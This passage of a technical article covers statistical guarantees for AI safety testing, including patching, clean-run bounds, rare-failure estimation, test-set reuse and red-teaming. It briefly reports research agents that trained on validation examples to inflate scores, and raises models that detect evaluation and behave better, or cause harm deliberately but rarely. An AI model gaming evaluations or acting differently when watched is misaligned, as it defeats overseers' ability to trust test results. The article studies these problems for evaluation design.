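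mε ≥ max(2M, 8 ln(1/δ)).

With M = 20 and the usual ε and δ, this means 40,000 inputs.

Suppose the latest version fails at a rate above ε. Every earlier version failed on all the same inputs and perhaps on more, so each of the m draws had a chance above ε of producing a mistake. The expected number of mistakes would be more than mε, which is at least 2M, yet the learner made no more than M. The chance of making so few mistakes is at most e^(−mε/8), and the second condition on m makes this at most δ. The draws aren't quite independent trials, because each patch changes the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues handle this by pairing every draw with an independent trial that succeeds with probability exactly ε.

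The bisecting filter doesn't meet the condition. Its starting version wrongly blocks the 115,712 scores from 524,288 to 639,999. After the failure at 600,000, the new version wrongly allows the 184,288 scores from 640,000 to 824,287. The second error set is larger and shares no scores with the first. The argument above fails at its first step, since a bad latest version no longer implies that the earlier versions were bad.

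A threshold filter can't have both a small mistake bound and error sets that only shrink. After the filter wrongly blocks 600,000, the right threshold could be as low as 600,001. If it is, raising the threshold any further would make the filter allow a request it had correctly blocked. The only safe patch that fixes the failure is therefore the smallest one. A filter that starts in the middle and always patches this way can fail 524,288 times, and the lemma would then require about a billion random requests.

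The condition suits problems in which each failure is isolated. Suppose a filter is right on everything except at most 20 individual requests, and the developers fix each failure by adding that request to a list of exceptions. Then the error set only shrinks and M is 20, so 40,000 random requests are enough, whichever version is current at the end. Zhang and colleagues apply the lemma to learners of this kind, which correct a label only at the input where the mistake occurred. They warn that a mistake bound on the training sequence "does not control an arbitrary output rule", as the filter released straight after its fix illustrates.

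### Which patched version to ship

For the filter, with M = 20, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the options compare as follows.

| Version to ship | Random requests needed | What the developers keep |
|---|---|---|
| First to survive 5,992 requests in a row | At most 120,000 | Current version and a counter |
| Fewest failures on a later test set | On the order of (M + ln(1/δ))/ε | Every version |
| First to pass the whole sample without a failure | 61,500 | Current version and the whole sample |
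| In use at a random moment | 400,000 | One version, if they pick the moment in advance |
| Latest, if error sets only shrink | 40,000 (does not apply to the bisecting filter) | Current version |

Nobody knows M for a large AI model, and its developers may not patch it conservatively. They might retrain the model on requests it already handled correctly, or rewrite part of the system for unrelated reasons. The compression argument then fails, because the list of failures no longer determines the new version.

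The longest-survivor rule needs only a small change to handle this. Instead of dividing δ equally among M versions, the developers can allow version k an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These allowances add up to at most δ, however many versions there are. Version k must then survive (1/ε) ln(k(k + 1)/δ) fresh random requests. For the eighth version, which follows seven patches, that is about 7,300. The proof doesn't depend on how the developers made the patches. But without a mistake bound, nothing guarantees that any version will ever pass.

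This rule probably comes closest to one that developers of a real system could follow. Any patch, even one that looks trivial, resets the count to zero, and they release a version that they haven't changed since its run began.

All these guarantees depend on independent random draws. The longest-survivor proof multiplies 1 − ε by itself s times, which is valid only if each request gives a faulty version an independent chance to fail. In the earlier example, every request scores 950,000, so the starting threshold would survive any run, even though it fails on 11% of requests spread evenly over the scores. The requests must also be independent of the version they test, so the developers can't count requests they consulted while making the patch.

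Patches can also respond to failures on inputs that were not drawn at random, such as requests chosen by a red team. The mistake bound covers both kinds of input, and the longest-survivor proof needs randomness only in the run that a version must survive. The inputs can also change from one version to the next. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) applies the standard conversion to users who alter their inputs to get past the current rule. This works because the users are drawn independently.

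## What does a clean test run show?

The longest-survivor rule requires about 6,000 correct answers in a row because any of 20 faulty versions might pass by luck. Developers with a single finished version need half as many. They stop changing the system, run it on fresh random requests and count the failures. If there are none, they can set an upper limit on its failure rate without a mistake bound or any knowledge of how the system works.

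### The rule of three

As in the earlier proofs, a system with failure rate p on Q gets n independent requests all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The ceiling is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 20 is about 2.996.

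Zero failures in 520 tests puts a ceiling of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Zero failures in 3,000 tests lowers the ceiling to about 0.1%, which still allows a million failures a day in a system that handles a billion requests a day. Lowering the ceiling to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

The 95% describes the test, which a system with a failure rate above the ceiling would pass less than 5% of the time. That doesn't make it 95% likely that a system that passed is below the ceiling, because that probability also depends on how likely the system was to be above the ceiling before the test. A system that passes can still have failures. The filter with its threshold at 700,000, which fails on one request in 10,000, would pass a test of 520 requests about 95% of the time.

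Developers could report such a ceiling without running more tests, but few benchmarks include one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures, typically without confidence intervals.

### How much evidence a clean run provides

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean run of an AI safety test should change someone's mind. Kaur works at APIsec, a security-testing company, and claims no new mathematics, only a new application of the 1983 result.

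The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the system fails at an unacceptable rate p. Under the second, it fails at half that rate, which counts as acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean run under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

Multiplying the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. With 520 prompts and p = 1%, the ratio is about 0.07, so a 50% prior probability of the unacceptable rate falls to about 7%. With p = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same prior falls only to about 44%.

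Kaur turns this into a table that lists how many independent prompts must be run without a failure to support each claim. The columns are the unacceptable failure rates that developers might want to rule out.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the unacceptable rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
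| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on what is at stake. A regulator who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the last row. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. The largest has enough prompts to support every claim about a rate of 1 in 100, but only the first claim about a rate of 1 in 1,000. A system that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would pass AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. These comparisons concern only the number of prompts, since the suites don't all measure the same thing. For example, one tests whether a model refuses harmless requests.

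Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts. Developers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Kaur then assumes that no test can have more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that limit, a clean run cannot even halve the odds for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, and Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for such rare failures. It is unclear whether help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, because these rates are largely unmeasured. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as failures would raise the measured rate, possibly above 1.4 in 100,000.

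The conclusion holds for any fixed limit on testing, but the limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption. With ten million prompts, the boundary would be a hundred times lower, though finding that many independent prompts may be difficult.

Kaur found that, in a comparison between a failure rate of 1% and half that rate, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both runs favour the lower rate, because a system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. When the higher rate is below about 0.13%, the single failure is the stronger evidence. For very rare failures, it nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean run barely changes them. A reproducible failure also proves that the system can fail in that way, but no number of clean tests can prove that it can't.

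### What counts as one test

These formulas count independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain families of prompts that share a template or paraphrase one another. If a model refuses one member of a family, it will probably refuse the others too. The standard correction replaces n with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 153, and the ceiling after a clean run would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur uses these values as an illustration and warns that the correction is only approximate. A full analysis would model the correlation directly.

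Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampling five answers to each, and reported that four prompts produced a harmful answer. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce one. Users receive individual answers, though, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. About half the answers to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the answers were clearly not independent.

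An adaptive campaign, in which a tester chooses each message after seeing the last reply, is an extreme case of dependence. Kaur counts a hundred such messages from one expert as a single test. A second test must start over with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

One failed campaign can be as informative as thousands of clean prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds that much. But if the campaign would also succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, five failed campaigns would reduce the odds by less than a factor of eight. A campaign that usually succeeds against unsafe models is therefore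 a good test only if it succeeds much less often against acceptable ones.

These success rates are invented, and measuring real ones is difficult. Testers would need to try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against them. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate. If the model under test can detect that it is being evaluated and behaves better because of it, a failed campaign is weaker evidence of safety than the calculation implies.

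### Benchmark prompts and real traffic

A clean run bounds the failure rate only on the distribution that the test prompts came from. Kaur tested how far benchmark prompts are from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resembled the real queries.

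This isn't surprising for benchmarks that imitate attackers, since the collection represents ordinary use. Kaur makes no claim about how close the benchmarks are to real attacks, because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks for comparison. Differences in wording also don't determine how much failure rates differ. A later section covers the assumptions that limit the difference in failure rates.

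Yu and colleagues suggest partially correcting benchmarks that contain only harmful requests by multiplying the failure rate for each category by that category's share of real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts in one benchmark, and such prompts make up about 5 in 10,000 real queries. An estimated one in 100,000 real queries, roughly, is therefore a self-harm prompt that the model fails to refuse. This estimate assumes that users phrase these requests much like the benchmark prompts.

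### Estimating failures without finding one

Developers need on the order of 1/p random test prompts to detect failures that occur at rate p. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a possible way around this limit. The Center wants to use the network's structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output, without finding an input that causes one.

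Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40). Developers could not feasibly sample enough inputs to find an example, but they could estimate each feature's frequency from a few thousand inputs.

One version of the method starts with a description of the input distribution and works through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it approximates the distribution of the activations (the numbers the network computes there), for example with a normal distribution that has the right averages and correlations. The approximation at the final layer gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

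The independence assumption is the weak point. A network's first layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might compute the same function again and check whether the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a layer-by-layer estimate that can't capture the function's structure would treat them as independent coin flips and put the chance of agreement at 50%.

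The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this flaw. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build the reliable catastrophe detector the method needs. Accurate estimates are computationally intractable in general, but the Center hopes for estimates good enough to reveal a model that sometimes causes harm deliberately, even if it does so extremely rarely during testing. In the Center's experiments up to that point, the approach had not outperformed importance sampling.

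*Importance sampling* draws inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each failure by the ratio of that input's probability under the original distribution to its probability under the altered one. The average weight over all draws, counting non-failures as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate. However, the method still has to find failures.

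Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. A model "failed" when it ranked a particular token, or piece of text, as the most likely to come next, which is harmless. Using about 4.3 billion samples, they chose tokens that the model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

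The main structural method split the final activations from each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better than both.

Later work makes that ranking less clear. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero. The structural method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

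Parulekar and Liu also tried a new structural method that approaches the rare output in stages and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. Which method scored best depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. For catastrophic risks, a method that errs on the high side may be preferable. They warn that their estimates are "not certified bounds", and that nobody has tested whether these results hold for modern large models.

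The Center has had a clearer success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method tracks averages, correlations and higher-order statistics through the layers without running any samples. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, it estimated probabilities near one in 600,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

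The method's guarantees apply only to random networks, and it doesn't account for the structure that training gives the weights. Wu and colleagues expect that extending it to trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which offers another way past the sampling limit. A prompt that gets a refusal on one attempt may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted output, and uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest in a larger set of prompts.

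The method fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts. On that line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst has a probability of 0.018 and the tenth-worst, which stands for the worst in 100, has 0.0003. Then −ln p halves from about 8 to about 4 as the number of prompts grows from 100 to 1,000. If the pattern continues, it will be 2 for the worst in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of 14% and 37%. The developers can therefore expect failures on larger numbers of prompts even if all 1,000 test prompts got a refusal.

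Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was about a factor of 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

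Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment on whether sampled answers contained useful information, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But the forecasts never covered more than about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requests is a millionfold increase. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

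In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to an individual prompt. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change by importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

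Their tests of Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests show why such estimates are needed. When the model gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues also checked whether their estimates could predict the worst probabilities among new prompts. They wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, made predictions from a random 30% of the paraphrases, and found the predictions reliable for the other 70%. This is a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and contained paraphrases of the same requests.

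Paraphrases are a bigger problem for such forecasts. For one request to the model Phi-4 about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. An ordinary rewording, not meant to trick the model, raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000.

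## Does a test result survive the fix it prompts?

Suppose developers test a model on 3,000 random prompts from Q and it fails on 30, or 1%. They patch all 30 failures and rerun the same 3,000 prompts without a failure. By the rule of three, no failures in 3,000 prompts puts the failure rate below about 0.1%, so the patches seem to have cut the rate tenfold.

The patches may have barely lowered the model's failure rate. If each patch only teaches the model the right answer to one prompt, and no single prompt makes up a noticeable share of Q, the model still fails on 1% of new prompts. The rule of three doesn't apply to the rerun, because a model patched on those prompts passes them whatever its failure rate on new ones. A test on fresh prompts would show whether the failure rate had fallen, since a model that still failed 1% of the time would pass 3,000 of them less than once in a trillion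 attempts.

The rerun still shows whether the patches broke any of the 2,970 answers that were already right. The compression argument from an earlier section still gives a valid upper bound on the error rate if a fixed procedure makes each patch from the failed prompts alone. With 30 failures in 3,000 prompts, that bound is about 3%, which doesn't rule out patches that only memorise the failed prompts.

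### The cost of asking again

Every score on a test set answers a question about one version of the system. If the developers choose k versions before seeing any scores, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · e^(−2ε²n).

The largest error therefore grows like √(log k / n). With 3,000 prompts and 95% confidence, it is at most 2.5 percentage points for one version and 4.2 for a thousand.

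This argument fails once a version depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on a test set of n hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits k lists of random labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each surviving list beats chance by an amount on the order of 1/√n, and the vote adds up these small advantages to an amount on the order of √(k/n). With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the combined list scores about 61% on the test set but would get only half of any new labels right.

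Only the final list depends on earlier scores, so one round of adaptation is enough to cause the error. The standard remedy is a fresh sample for each question. With a fixed supply of data, this leaves n/k inputs per question and again gives an error of order √(k/n), so in the worst case reusing the whole test set is about as bad as splitting it into k pieces.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) found in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that adding random noise to every score reduces the data needed to answer k adaptive questions at a given accuracy from the order of k to roughly √k. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics so that changing one record barely alters the probability of any result. Developers who see only these noisy scores can learn about Q as a whole, but they learn too little about individual test prompts to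 tailor a version to them.

### Hiding most of the answer

A *reusable holdout* goes further and usually withholds the score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes one in which developers have an open set of prompts and can consult a hidden set only through an algorithm. The algorithm compares the results of each version of the system on the two sets. If the results are close, it reports only that. If they differ, the version has overfitted to the open set, and the developers receive the hidden-set score with random noise added. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer is exponential in the size n of the hidden set, as long as it detects overfitting no more than about n² times.

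The same paper gives a simpler argument based on counting. If everything the developers have learned from the hidden set fits into b bits, they could have received at most 2^b different messages, and so produced at most 2^b different versions. The chance of a misleading result is then at most 2^b times what it would be for one version fixed in advance.

Suppose a tester runs each version on the same n hidden prompts and reports only "pass" if it gets all of them right and "fail" otherwise. Until a version passes, the developers hear only "fail", so the versions they submit don't depend on which prompts are in the set. If they submit at most 20 versions, the chance that any version with a failure rate above ε passes is at most 20 · (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, one set of 5,992 hidden prompts is enough for all 20 versions, whereas the longest-survivor rule might need that many fresh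 prompts for each. But the developers never learn which prompts failed, so they have to look elsewhere for failures to patch.

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the *Ladder*, reveals more. They designed it for machine learning competitions, where participants want to see their scores. The Ladder announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a step η, and it rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

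Since scores lie between 0 and 1, at most about 1/η improvements can occur. A list of their times and scores describes the whole history in roughly (1/η) · log(k/η) bits. Larger steps reveal less but make the scores coarser, and the best step size gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This error depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, even if the participant is trying to cheat.

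The guarantee covers the best score so far, not the score of every submission. It is also much too coarse for rare failures, because even with a million test prompts and 100 submissions, the proven error bound is about three percentage points. Participants can also weaken the protection by opening extra accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

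Safety tests often report a separate score for each of several kinds of harm. A submission that isn't the best overall may still be the best on some combination of these criteria, so there are many more occasions to release information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test set must grow like log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but like √k once the number of criteria is of the order of log k.

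They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a random rule for choosing which of two existing models should answer each prompt, and the final system combined the promising rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed the criterion scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every criterion, the final system ranked first on the reused prompts but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average. When the leaderboard revealed only new records on a single overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks used thousands of submissions designed to exploit chance, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development does anything similar.

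### How much overfitting happens in practice

The best-known evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm comes from image classification. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, which researchers had then been using for almost ten years, by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They split such a drop into three parts:

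- an *adaptivity gap*, from fitting models to the old test images,
- a *distribution gap*, from differences between the old and new sources of images,
- ordinary sampling error.

With 10,000 new images, sampling error was at most about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation was unlikely to explain the rest of the drop. Adaptation should have made later models lose more, because researchers had had longer to tune them to the old images. But the models kept almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Keeping only the easiest new images also recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. These results are reassuring about reusing a test set, but they mean that even a careful attempt to reproduce Q can miss by enough to lower accuracy by 11 points.

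Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested the effect by training 36,000 image and language models. In each run, they chose the best of 30 training configurations, using either a separate validation set or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated scores slightly but barely changed the rankings, provided that every model got the same treatment. The theory predicts roughly this result, because they drew all 30 configurations at random and none depended on an earlier score. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the adaptive case.

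AI research agents do adapt their work to earlier results. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus improve models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, seeing only a validation score after each. The results held up on separate data for all eight datasets. Agents told only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that good training strategies can be described briefly. A fresh agent could usually match the original's performance from a 32-token description, which is too short to carry much information about particular validation examples.

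They then gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several tasks, they also made memorisation more rewarding, for example by adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. The agents had often trained on the validation examples.

Patching resembles this second experiment more than the first. Developers who fix 30 failed prompts have seen the prompts, not just a score, and are trying to make those prompts pass. They may well want a general fix, which the agents had no reason to seek. Still, the reassuring results on reuse mostly come from people and agents who saw only scores, so those results probably shouldn't count for much here.

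Public test sets allow the most extreme overfitting. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a small model deliberately overfitted to public test data outscored the leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on nine of the ten tasks in the HELM Lite benchmark and scored zero on the tenth.

The evidence on safety tests is more worrying than the ImageNet result but harder to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety filters on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The most accurate filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones, while another filter lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the filters had trained on the public prompts. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as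 business or research tasks, so they may have been harder. In Recht and colleagues' terms, the comparison can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. *GuardNet* (2026) similarly treats a widely used detector's perfect score on a test that overlaps with public data as a sign of memorisation.

### Getting a valid claim back

The most direct solution is to test each patched version on fresh prompts from Q, as the longest-survivor rule does. Prompts that led to a patch can join a permanent set for catching old failures that return. If each version needs 3,000 fresh prompts, 20 rounds of patching require 60,000 reliably labeled prompts. Developers can use fewer by first checking each patch on old prompts and saving fresh ones for versions they seriously intend to release.

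New prompts also have to differ from the patched ones in substance. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that more than 45% of the prompts in AdvBench are nearly identical to another prompt in the set, and that models that score well on standard safety datasets no longer do so when the prompts are reworded. If developers patched failures in one random half of AdvBench and tested on the other, many of the test prompts would be near copies of ones they had already patched, so a patch that only memorised those prompts would appear to generalise.

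Developers can avoid this by withholding whole families of attacks. For example, they might patch failures that involve role-play and then test on requests hidden in code, having used no such requests during patching. This is a much better test of whether a fix extends beyond the examples that led to it. However, a statistical claim about new families has to count families, not prompts. If a patched model resists five withheld families chosen at random, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of families that still succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, however many prompts each family contains. Once developers use a withheld family to make a patch, they can no longer count it toward this bound.

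An independent organization can hold the test prompts so that developers don't see them. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons with separate practice and hidden prompts. Developers can patch failures on the practice prompts, and the hidden ones can still test the patched system. This matters because most safety benchmarks give developers a fixed target. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 they reviewed test only known risks that the designers specified in advance.

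Custody doesn't limit what the results reveal. AILuminate grades a system on a five-step scale, both overall and for each of 12 hazard categories. These 13 grades can convey up to 30 bits per run, compared with one bit for "pass" or "fail". By the counting argument, a custodian who wants to keep reusing the hidden prompts should limit the number of runs, report less detail, or both. With a hosted model, the custodian also has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, so they stay hidden only if the developer doesn't keep them.

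## Does red-teaming act as a random sample or as an adversary?

Results on fresh prompts drawn from the distribution Q support a claim about Q. Red-teamers, however, usually choose prompts because they expect them to cause failures, so it is unclear which distribution, if any, their results describe. Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes *debug testing*, which looks for defects so that developers can remove them, from *operational testing*, which measures how reliable the software is. Operational testing depends on drawing inputs at random from a profile of real use, a method that debug testers tend to ignore.

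The conclusions developers can draw from red-teaming depend on how the red team finds its prompts. Suppose a red team tests the bisecting filter, which has a mistake bound of 20, and the developers patch every failure the team reports.

- If the red team draws requests independently from some fixed distribution R, a long enough run without a failure gives a PAC guarantee on R. This distribution reflects the testers' habits and may look nothing like real use.
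- If the red team always finds a counterexample when one exists, the filter is right on every input after at most 20 patches.
- If the red team searches as well as it can and sometimes gives up, it finds at most 20 failures in total. When it stops finding them, the developers can't tell whether any are left.

In most real exercises, testers search for failures but sometimes stop before finding them all. After the filter's first patch, which moves the threshold to 824,288, testers who send only requests with scores above 900,000 will never see another failure, although the filter still allows 184,288 harmful scores. The limit of 20 failures is more useful when testers exceed it, because a 21st failure would prove that one of the developers' assumptions is false. There may be no threshold that is right on every request, or someone may have mislabelled a request.

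### Asking whether a rule is right everywhere

A tester who never misses a failure can answer what Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls an *equivalence query*. The learner proposes a rule, and the tester replies "yes" if the rule is right on every input and otherwise gives a counterexample. The learner does not choose which counterexample it gets, so its method must work with any of them.

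In one of Angluin's examples, the learner tries to describe all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. It proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The reply is "no", with a counterexample in which the first hand has a pair of twos and the second a pair of jacks. A *membership query*, by contrast, asks only whether one hand beats another, much as a test prompt checks a single answer.

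Bounds on equivalence queries and bounds on mistakes are nearly interchangeable. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Online Learning, Mistake Bounds, Perceptron Algorithm* leave the proof as an exercise. Given a learner with mistake bound M, the developers submit its current rule as a query and feed any counterexample back to the learner. The learner errs on every counterexample, so there are at most M of them. The query after the last counterexample gets a "yes", for a total of at most M + 1 queries, or 21 for the filter. Conversely, a learner that needs N queries can keep using its current rule until it makes a mistake, then treat the mistake as the reply to a query. It makes at most N mistakes.

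Angluin shows that a majority vote over the remaining rules needs only about log₂ N queries for a class of N rules, as the halving algorithm would suggest. But the majority's answers may not match any single rule in the class, and learning can take far more queries if every proposal has to be in the class. For example, when each rule marks exactly one score as harmful, a learner that can start by allowing everything makes only one mistake. If every version has to block exactly one score, each reply can be the score that was wrongly blocked, which eliminates only one candidate, so the developers might need 1,048,575 patches.

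Developers may still have good reasons to stay within a class. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that updates to a deployed model usually adjust the parameters of a fixed architecture. In their example of what can go wrong outside the class, a majority vote over possible rankings can place A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking.

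Braverman and colleagues assume that counterexamples are less hostile. They call a source of counterexamples *symmetric* if it would choose them the same way after the proposed rule and the right rule were swapped. A source that chooses at random is symmetric. In the single-score example, a wrong version and the right rule disagree on two scores, the one wrongly blocked and the one wrongly allowed. A random choice between them reveals the right rule half the time. Braverman and colleagues prove that, for any finite class, a learner facing a symmetric source needs, on average, a number of queries on the order of the Littlestone dimension.

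Red teams and users may well report different kinds of mistakes. Testers who look only for harmful requests that get through would find the right score immediately, while users who complain only about wrongly blocked requests could take a million complaints to reveal it. But the testers would find nothing wrong with a filter that blocks everything. In Angluin's terms, they answer a *superset query*, which checks only whether the rule covers everything it should.

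Users also tend to flag an answer as wrong without supplying the right one. This makes no difference for a filter, because there is only one other label. With k possible answers, Braverman and colleagues' bound rises from order d to order d · k · log k, where d is the Littlestone dimension.

### Replacing the reply with random samples

Angluin concedes that a human expert may not be able to answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggests testing each proposed rule on random inputs instead. Any failure serves as the counterexample. If there are no failures, the learner proceeds as though the reply had been "yes". *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) restates the number of samples that should replace the i-th query:

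qᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε, rounded up.

This gives the i-th query at most a δ/2^i chance of wrongly accepting a rule with a failure rate above ε. These chances add up to at most δ, however many queries the learner makes.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 3,689 requests and the 21st takes 17,552. The 21 queries together take about 223,000 requests, nearly twice the longest-survivor rule's maximum of 120,000, but Angluin's formula doesn't require knowing the mistake bound. The allowances of δ/(k(k + 1)) described earlier don't require it either, and because they shrink more slowly, they would reduce the total to about 157,000.

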